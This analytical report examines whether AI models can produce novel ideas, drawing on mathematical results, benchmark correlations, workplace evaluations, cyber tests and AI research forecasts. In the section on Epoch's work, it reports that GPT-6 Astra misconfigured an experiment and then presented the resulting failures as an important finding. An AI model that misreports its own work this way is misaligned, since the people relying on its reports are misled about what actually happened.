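The search for elliptic curves of high rank fits the sceptics' description much better. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. The record rank was 28 in 2006 and 29 in 2024. With the help of AI, it rose to 30 and then 31 in August 2026, and has since reached 32.

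All the new record curves came from a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Elkies found that slicing a particular surface in the right way produces curves of high rank. Samuel Li estimates that he and others have since searched about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32. Li also found several other surfaces that work about as well as the original.

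These curves are new instances of a known pattern, and finding them hasn't helped answer the larger question of whether ranks have a limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the record curves, thinks an answer will need "some kind of genuine new idea". His collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

Even a very famous problem can be solved with a known plan. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, with speeds growing without limit. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, proved that it can. Their strategy, which Tao describes as one of the expected paths, was to use a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The difficulty was in carrying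 out the plan, so the proof is strong evidence of the models' technical ability but little evidence of whether they can devise a plan nobody has considered.

### The reply that all of this is recombination

A sceptic could argue that all these proofs recombine existing mathematics. Schneier sorted earlier AI results into counterexamples and unexpected uses of known techniques. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results (21 percent), so counterexamples are no longer the main part of the record. It is harder to test whether the other results are unexpected uses of known techniques, because the answer depends on how small a step can count as a "known technique".

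If the parts can be arbitrarily small, every proof counts as recombination. Rubinstein's checks confirm that the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis rests on Lean's three standard axioms. In that sense it recombines a few rules of logic, but so does any human proof translated into Lean. The 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which Gowers uses as his standard for a surprising idea, would also count as recombination, because it relies mostly on counting polynomials and on undergraduate linear algebra.

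If all human discoveries are recombinations, then saying that AI can only recombine does not rule out any discovery that people have made. Premise 2 needs an example of something people have done that goes beyond recombination.

Sceptics can defend the claim by defining the parts as larger units, such as the theorems and techniques that specialists know by name. At that level, the weaker Riemann result is a combination, while the code in the Unique Games proof goes beyond combination if Moshkovitz is right. But a lot of admired human work is also combination at this level. In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on it substantially within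 weeks.

Applying this standard fairly requires knowing which steps came from earlier work, and OpenAI's papers make that difficult. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, and she says that OpenAI's papers do not attribute ideas properly. A step with a missing citation can look original when it isn't, so the poor attribution probably makes the models seem more inventive than they are. Rubinstein's draft guide is more useful because it lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. Specialists can subtract those results to get a reasonable first estimate of what the proof added.

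These results do not refute a narrower version of the sceptics' claim. People posed all the problems described here, some of them many decades ago, and solving them does not show that a model can decide which new questions are worth asking or build a theory that others adopt. Schneier's essay named sustained theory-building as the models' main weakness, and a list of solved conjectures is weak evidence against that view.

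### What a proof checker contributes

Another reply is that AI succeeds in mathematics only because proofs can be checked automatically. Software such as Lean can verify a proof, much as a crash detector confirms a memory error, so a system with enough computing power could try huge numbers of arguments and keep the one that passes.

Blind search of this kind cannot account for most of OpenAI's results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. A proof with 20 steps and ten plausible moves at each has 10²⁰ possible paths. Even at one token per path, 20 million tokens would cover only one path in five trillion. Either the proofs involved far fewer real choices, or the model had some ability to recognize a promising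 direction. The elliptic curve search, by contrast, did depend on examining an enormous number of candidates.

Some results took much longer than average. OpenAI says the weaker Riemann result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours.

Some results also lacked a computer-checked proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean version, and OpenAI was still adding more. By then the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The model could evidently produce many proofs without a finished Lean version to confirm them, though checked answers may still have been essential in its training.

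A way to check answers is not enough on its own either. Nobody has found a proof that ranks have a limit, although a computer could check one as easily as any other proof. The model also failed on most of the problems it attempted, even though mathematicians could have checked a correct solution to any of them.

Checking a proof also reveals little about its originality. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of an earlier Navier–Stokes result from OpenAI did not correspond to the written one. Someone who read the written proof to find out where its ideas came from would have been judging a different argument from the one the computer had checked.

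The reply identifies a real limit on the evidence, but that limit concerns whether answers can be checked, whereas premise 2 concerns whether ideas are familiar or new. The Unique Games proof can be checked, and it apparently required new ideas. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He considers this alarming because people can test improvements to AI. These proofs are much weaker evidence about work with no reliable test, such as judging whether a new theory is worth developing.

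### Counting the failures

Companies also choose what to announce. When OpenAI presented solutions to ten major problems in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said it had tried others without success (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). He did not say how many. In *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), Calegari passed on a rumour that the ten came from about 500 attempts.

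OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems for the October release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI classified 63 percent of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. Earlier in the year, models received ten research questions in an independent test called First Proof. Howlett (2026) reports the best score in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

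| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, June 2026 | 10 | 6 or 7 | 60–70% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about 500 (rumour) | 10 | about 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, all results | about 4,000 | 372 | about 9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, full solutions only | about 4,000 | about 234 | about 6% |

The problems differed greatly in difficulty, so the shares are not a trend. The model made no reported progress on more than 90 percent of the problems it tried, but someone who saw only the 372 results might think it could solve nearly any open problem.

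Unreported failures inflate estimates of how often models succeed, but they don't affect whether a given proof is correct. If premise 2 means that models never solve problems needing a new kind of idea, one clear success refutes it, however many failures came before. Testing the weaker reading, that they rarely do, requires knowing how many attempts were made.

Nobody had solved any of these problems when the model received them, so its failure on 91 percent of them does not show a weakness peculiar to AI. Its successes could still be concentrated among problems that suited it, such as those that could be solved by combining existing ideas from fields whose specialists seldom talk to each other.

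This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky points out that it was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, though he grants that one could reasonably suspect AI of solving the famous problems that were easiest for it. The Unique Games proof has the better claim to a new kind of idea, but it came from the batch of 4,000. It would therefore help to have specialists sort all 4,000 problems by whether they seemed to need a new kind of idea, without knowing which ones the model had solved. If the model did much worse on those that did, that would be the best support so far for premise 2.

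## Whether scores on familiar tasks predict scores on novel ones

A quicker way to test premise 2 than having specialists sort 4,000 problems by hand is to compare models' scores on ordinary benchmarks with their scores on deliberately unfamiliar tests. Models that do better on the first generally do better on the second, which counts against the strict form of the premise. But the relation is too loose to predict how well a particular new model will handle novel tasks. In autumn 2026, the best models did far better on one well-known novel test than their earlier scores suggested, yet the leading model still failed nearly all of a set of hard open problems.

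### Fitting a line

Researchers can score many models on a familiar test and a novel one, plot each model as a point, and fit a line. The most useful check is to fit the line without the newest models and then measure how far they fall from it.

Percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, so it helps to convert each score p to its *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes about 2.2, and 99 percent about 4.6. The line is then

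novel log-odds = a + b × familiar log-odds.

If b is zero, getting better at familiar tasks doesn't help with novel ones, which the strict form of premise 2 predicts. If b is about 1 and a is negative, novel tasks are harder by a constant amount, but improvement on familiar tasks carries over to them.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared how well image classifiers labelled pictures like those in their training data with how well they labelled pictures from other sources. Models that were better at the first were very consistently better at the second, though this did not hold for a few datasets, including one of tissue samples. The new pictures mostly showed new examples of familiar categories, so the study is weak evidence about anything more novel.

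### A constant handicap

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 1 and a is −2. A model's odds of success on a novel task are then its odds on a familiar one divided by e², or about 7.4. A model that succeeds on 90 percent of familiar tasks has odds of 9 to 1, so its odds on novel tasks are about 1.2 to 1, a success rate of about 55 percent.

| Familiar score | Novel score | Gap in percentage points |
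|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 9 |
| 50% | 12% | 38 |
| 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 99% | 93% | 6 |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.6 |

The gap between familiar and novel scores stays above 30 points while the familiar score climbs from 40 to 92 percent. It is wider when the familiar score is 73 percent than when it is 50, so someone who checked at those two points might conclude that the models were only getting better at what they had practised. The gap then closes quickly, with the novel score rising 38 points as the familiar score rises from 90 to 99 percent. Anyone following only the familiar test could easily think that progress had slowed, because scores on it were already near the maximum.

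### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

A single benchmark is a narrow measure of familiar skill, so forecasters often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

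1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model with C equal to D should score 50 percent. In log-odds, the formula is simply α(C − D), a straight line.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of known scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the extremes provide little information.

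The slope determines how suddenly a benchmark goes from hard to easy. The first ARC-AGI test and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent. WeirdML's slope is 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. A handicap of two in log-odds therefore equals about 10 ECI points at ARC-AGI's slope and 25 at WeirdML's.

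A single scale makes sense only if one common factor explains most of the differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the scale for simple forecasts. The scale fits some benchmarks well. GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166, for which the formula gives a score of about 98.7 percent on the first ARC-AGI test, and the listed score for its model family is 98.5 percent. But Epoch uses ARC-AGI scores to fit the curve, so this is not an independent prediction.

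Some evidence also suggests that scores depend on more than one factor. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but three points behind on a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, so ranking benchmarks by difficulty would give different orders for people and AI.

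The ECI has no term for novelty. If a model does worse on unfamiliar tasks than its other scores suggest, the fit treats the shortfall as noise. Two models can therefore have the same ECI but perform very differently on unfamiliar tasks.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known current test of that ability. The ARC Prize foundation, which made it, describes it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An agent gets no instructions, so it has to explore each turn-based game, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan its moves. The games assume only basic knowledge. About 500 members of the public tried them, and people could solve every game.

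Early results fit the sceptics' view. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.1 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

Part of that rise came from the harness. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Because the games were equally unfamiliar in both cases, much of the remaining difficulty under the standard harness was in keeping track of earlier work.

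With the second harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because an AI system might need to try far more moves to solve a game. Astra made up a shorthand for each game and used it to note where objects were and which actions to take next. It had to discover each game's rules by playing, so recall is a poor explanation for its success.

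ARC Prize does not call the result artificial general intelligence. The games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most real problems. Winning one probably takes a new combination of simple ideas about objects and movement rather than a new kind of idea.

### How well older scores predicted the jump

ARC Prize lists both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 models from July to November 2026, enough for a rough version of the test described above. ARC-AGI-2 uses still puzzles instead of games, and developers have known its format since March 2025, so it can stand for the familiar test. Only four of the 19 models date from July or August. A line through the log-odds of those four gives these predictions for some of the later ones:

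| Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Predicted ARC-AGI-3 score | Actual ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 1% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 3% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 6% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 11% | 35.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 25% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6 | 95.0% | 32% | 99.95% |

Seven of the 15 later models scored below 82 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and the line's predictions were within three percentage points for six of them. For the other eight models, the predictions were between 24 and 82 points too low. Four models are very few for fitting a line, and ARC Prize's list does not include the harness each model used. But even with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, about twice the prediction.

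These errors are in the opposite direction from what premise 2 suggests. The strongest models improved much more on the newer test than on the older one.

With all 19 models included, the correlation between the two sets of log-odds is 0.88, counting anything above 99.9 percent as 99.9. Despite this high correlation, the models are scattered so widely around the line that a prediction of 50 percent has a 95 percent range of roughly 1 to 99 percent. For example, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5 percent on the first ARC-AGI test and were about two points apart on the second, but on the third, one scored 2.6 percent and the other 72.4 percent.

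The ECI put the two models in the right order but did no better at predicting the size of the jump. Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol an ECI of 162 and GPT-6 Astra 166. The GPT-5.6 family scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. If that test had the same slope as the first ARC-AGI test, four more ECI points would have raised the score to only about 16 percent.

### Problems with no known answer

Open mathematical problems are novel in a stronger sense, because no one has an answer that a model could have learned. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page describes 50 such problems, each with a *verifier*, a program that checks proposed solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians proposed the problems and an editorial board judged their importance. Problems in the easiest tier are at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on each.

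A solution to one of these problems can still be a new instance of a known pattern. The record-breaking elliptic curves are one example, since the collection includes the search for curves of high rank. Another problem was to build a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and -1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with solving it, after a team of three people and Claude reported a solution. Mathematicians have studied such grids since the 19th century, so the result is a new instance of a known kind of object, regardless of how it was found.

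Epoch retires each problem once somebody solves it and reports no percentage scores for individual models, so readers can't use the collection to measure how well the ECI predicts success. Epoch also favors problems that ask for a specific object or algorithm, because a program can check those. It guesses that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems have no solution a verifier could accept, so even a perfect solver would fail on some.

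Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a related test that does give scores. It consists of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose because he considered them important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

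In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a fixed list and a fixed budget avoid the problem of undisclosed failures and costs. But two successes in total are too few to show how closely scores follow the ECI.

The same model does far better on familiar mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4 of the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. The drop from 98 to 3 percent cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 1,600, far more than the factor of 7.4 in the illustrative model.

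The drop could come from unfamiliarity or from difficulty, since the open problems are also much harder. First Proof (2026) helps separate the two. Its October test used ten research problems that mathematicians had solved in at most 12 pages, and the organizers published the human solutions only after the test. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten, and a harness that ran the same model at much greater expense solved nine. Astra can therefore solve many research problems whose solutions it has probably never seen. Much of its trouble with the Erdős problems must come from their difficulty.

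The Lean requirement adds to that difficulty. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. OpenAI's October release was less strict, since many of its proofs had no complete Lean version at first. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

Forecasters can't treat Astra's 3 percent average on the Erdős problems as its chance of solving the next open problem, because some of the problems were within its reach and most were far outside it. Epoch AI ran Astra on the problems again with larger budgets and varied set-ups, spending over $220,000 in all. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more at least once, but it failed to solve most of the remaining problems in 172 attempts. If every attempt at every problem had a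 3 percent chance of success, the probability of 172 failures in a row would be about one in 200.

### Epoch's own work

Ordinary professional work is novel in a different way, because each job has its own circumstances even though few of the individual steps are new. The results usually can't be checked automatically. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

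The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The researchers dropped one task because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try.

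The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two were roughly tied on the ECI and GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly ahead on ARC-AGI-3.

Hong found that, on research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They had trouble picking out the most important findings and favoured their own output over better work by people. This is some of the best current support for the sceptics, because it concerns the same generation of models that mastered ARC-AGI-3. But relying on a first attempt is also a failure of persistence and judgement. A model might be able to produce a better idea on its fifth try but stop before then, or produce it and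 fail to recognize that it is better.

The 17-point gap also depends on a small set of tasks from one organization. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but still considered it bad at software engineering. Which of the two models is better at unfamiliar work probably depends on the kind of work.

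Other tests of open-ended ability also give mixed results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. That report predates GPT-6 Astra, which learns the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games as it plays. Owen's early conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) is that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

### Why the correlation weakens at the top

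Scores on familiar and novel tasks can be strongly correlated across all models but almost uncorrelated among the best few. Similarly, height helps predict which of two random adults would win a basketball game, but it is much less useful for comparing professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

For a group of models whose familiar scores vary less than those of all models, the expected correlation is

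ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where r is the correlation across all models and u is the group's spread in familiar scores divided by the spread for all models. The formula assumes that models are scattered equally widely around the line at every level. If r is 0.9 and the best models cover a fifth of the full spread, the correlation among them is only about 0.38.

The ARC-AGI scores show a milder version of this. Among the eight models above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the correlation with ARC-AGI-3 was still 0.77, though eight models are too few to estimate it well. The first ARC-AGI test could no longer distinguish the top models. Seven shared its top listed score of 98.5 percent, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores ranged from 35 to 100 percent.

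A strong overall correlation is therefore good evidence that a frontier model will handle novel tasks better than a model from two years earlier, but weak evidence about which of two frontier models will do better. Differences like Epoch's 17-point gap between near-equals are to be expected.

### When a novel test becomes familiar

A test stays novel only until developers start to train for it. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, plain language models scored zero and the best public reasoning systems scored in single digits, according to ARC Prize (2025). By November 2026 the top score was 95.8 percent. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent in about six months.

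The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones, so memorizing the public ones isn't enough. But a developer could build thousands of similar games and reward a model for exploring them well. The model would still find unfamiliar rules in each new game, but it would have had plenty of practice at working out unexplained games. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores might reflect a broad improvement in handling novelty, or practice at this particular kind. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without knowing what the companies trained their models on.

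Scores on a test's public examples do not always predict scores even on the hidden part of the same test. ARC Prize (2026) mentions a competition entrant who found that results on the public games did not predict the official score well. Even a new test can be less novel than it looks if its unseen problems have equivalents in the training data.

Indirect evidence suggests that some developers train for benchmarks more than others. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for the benchmarks in its index, and sees some signs that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. In May 2026, it measured open-weight models as about four months behind on general benchmarks. But in First Proof's October test, a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none of the ten problems, and reviewers thought it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. That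 puts it about ten months behind on new research problems. One system and ten problems don't establish a general rule, but we would expect this wider gap if training for benchmarks had raised open-weight models' scores on familiar tasks.

Open problems also become familiar once somebody publishes the answers. Epoch AI therefore plans to leave out any Erdős problem solved before a model's training data ends, and to compare models on the rest. Its other collection carries a different risk, because the programs that check answers can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI sells access to these programs. As of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer, and nothing indicates that it has trained on them.

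The safest comparison uses each set of problems once, soon after people write it, and scores many models at the same time. First Proof comes closest, with ten new problems in each batch and the next batch due in January 2027. But with only ten problems, a model that solves seven has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 40 to 89 percent for its solve rate, so it would take several batches to measure how far scores on novel problems differ from scores on familiar ones.

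## What the answer changes in forecasts

If the sceptics are right that models rarely produce new kinds of idea, how much this should change a forecast depends on premise 3, that the future capabilities that matter need such ideas. Most paid work and most cyberattacks don't need them, so the sceptics' claim could be true and have little effect on those forecasts. It matters much more for forecasts about AI research.

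### Value and harm from familiar work

Most paid work applies known methods to new cases. An accountant can prepare a thousand tax returns without inventing new accounting methods. The value of automating such work depends on cost and reliability, and very little on originality. Epoch AI cites an example of such automation from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks.

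Attackers don't need originality either. In a controlled test that Epoch AI described in November 2026, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, so Firefox's developers already knew about every flaw it used.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a longer attack, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Taking over the simulated company network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended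 systems. AISI recommends ordinary precautions such as installing updates and controlling access, which would make little sense if the danger came mainly from new kinds of attack.

More capable models do not automatically cause more harm. In Epoch AI's data from October 2026, the number of cyber incidents has stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. Companies may have restricted the most dangerous uses, or defenders may have benefited as much as attackers, but in either case a lack of new ideas is not what held attackers back.

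### Forecasts about AI research

New ideas are more likely to be necessary in AI research. A model that could only recombine known techniques could still write code and run experiments, but people would have to supply any new kind of idea. For roughly this reason, the LessWrong commenter expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2, not 10.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

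The public part of the data is also consistent with a bigger model accounting for part of the apparent acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

A twofold speed-up is at the top of the commenter's range, but it may require researchers' work to speed up by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate.

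Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Tripling that rate without more computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

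A tenfold speed-up would limit how much research can depend on ideas that AI can't help with. Suppose a share q of researchers' time went to work that AI does not speed up at all. Even if AI made everything else instantaneous, researchers could work at most 1/q times as fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore means that q is at most 10 percent, and a fourfold speed-up means it is at most 25 percent. Either new kinds of idea took up little of researchers' time, or AI is helping with them too, or Anthropic has been making progress without them.

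This counts against premise 3 for AI research over the past year. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because useful combinations might start to run out. Cotra notes that a simple extrapolation, in which each speedup leads to further speedups, implies superintelligence within a year. That forecast requires improvements to come ever faster. If improvements increasingly require new kinds of ideas that models can't supply, the acceleration would slow. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but outsiders can't check the evidence.

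### A three-part forecast

A forecaster doesn't have to settle the whole dispute before making a prediction. It is enough to split the target into new instances, new combinations and new kinds, estimate the success rate for each, and weight each rate by its share of the target:

overall success rate = Σ share × success rate.

The figures in this example are illustrative:

| Grade of novelty | Share of tasks | Success rate | Contribution to the total |
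|---|---|---|---|
| New instance | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| New combination | 18% | 50% | 9% |
| New kind | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| All tasks | 100% | – | 81% |

The model succeeds on 81 percent of tasks overall, but on only 10 percent of those that require a new kind of idea. A forecaster who applied the overall rate to those tasks would greatly overestimate how often the model succeeds.

The dispute over new kinds barely affects the total. Lowering the success rate for new kinds from 10 percent to zero leaves the total at 81 percent, and raising it to 50 percent brings the total to 82 percent. Raising the rate for new combinations from 30 to 70 percent has a larger effect, moving the total from 78 to 85 percent. Forecasts for an ordinary mix of work would therefore benefit more from better measurements of how well models combine known parts.

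The weights should match the purpose of the forecast. If 2 percent of tasks produce half the value, as a rare breakthrough might for a drug company, each type of task has to be weighted by its share of the value. With weights of 40, 10 and 50 percent and the same success rates, the total falls to 46 percent.

Averaging is also the wrong calculation for a project in which every step has to succeed. If a project has ten new-instance steps, two new combinations and one new kind, its chance of success is 0.9¹⁰ × 0.5² × 0.1, or a little under 1 percent. If a person supplies the one new idea, the chance rises to about 9 percent. Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis may have been divided somewhat like this.

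Historical records can help a forecaster estimate the shares. For example, Stone's review of attackers' zero-days found that 2 of 58 were novel. Tests with disguised code, or with problems that have no equivalents in training, can estimate the success rates for new instances and combinations. Nobody has a good measurement of the success rate for new kinds, so a forecaster should use a wide range for it.

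The rates will also change, and the two sides disagree about how. On the log-odds scale, going from 10 to 50 percent takes the same improvement as going from 50 to 90. Suppose models improve by that amount over the next year. If the improvement applies to all three grades, the rates become about 99, 90 and 50 percent, and the total is 96 percent. If new kinds stay at 10 percent, as premise 2 in its strict form implies, the total is 95 percent. The totals are too close to show which side is right, but tracking new kinds separately would show it, because their rate would be either 50 percent or 10.

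### What Epoch's cyber index measures

Security forecasts need this kind of split because the best overall measure covers only part of security. That measure is a cyber version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines about fifteen security benchmarks. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

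Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, not whether it can find one. ExploitBench gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards points for each of 16 levels of control it gains. ExploitGym does something similar with 898 flaws in several programs. Some benchmarks test both skills, such as one in which models have to find and exploit flaws in 405 programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. But the best models have nearly mastered every public benchmark that Epoch AI knows of for finding flaws in source code.

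The seven months therefore mainly measure skill at turning known flaws into attacks. That often takes a new combination of techniques, but it doesn't require recognizing a new kind of flaw. A forecaster could reasonably use the index to predict how quickly attackers will exploit a flaw after its disclosure, but it is little help in predicting when a model might discover something like Spectre.

GLM 5.3's results already justify forecasting a high success rate for attacks on systems that lack recent fixes. The forecast rate for attacks that chain several flaws together should be lower but rise quickly. There is no clear record of an AI system finding a new kind of flaw, so that forecast has to rest on evidence from other fields. The Unique Games proof is a reason to set that rate above zero.

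### Whether the flaws will run out

Any forecast of how many vulnerabilities AI will find also depends on how many there are. Ecologists use a method called *capture–recapture* to estimate the number of animals they can't see. They catch some fish, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch and check how many have marks.

With software, two separate scans take the place of the two catches. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

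N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one scan finds 200 flaws, another finds 150, and 60 of these are found by both. The first scan found 60 of the second scan's 150, or 40 percent. If the first scan found 40 percent of all flaws, the total is 200/0.4, or 500. Together the scans have found 290 different flaws, so about 210 remain.

Chance alone gives this estimate a margin of about 80 in either direction. Shared blind spots can cause a far larger error. If the program also contains 300 logic flaws that neither scan can recognize, the true total is 800, but the estimate is still 500. Two AI models trained on similar data may well miss the same kinds of flaw. Flaws that are easy for both models to find also make the estimate too low, because they increase the overlap between the scans.

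Tools that specialize in different flaws cause the opposite error. Groß compared Big Sleep, an AI system, with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that searches very differently. Big Sleep reported 45 vulnerabilities in six months. If Groß's two estimates of the overlap (25 percent and roughly 60 percent) are the share of Fuzzilli's flaws that Big Sleep also catches, the method gives a total of 180 with the lower estimate and about 75 with the higher.

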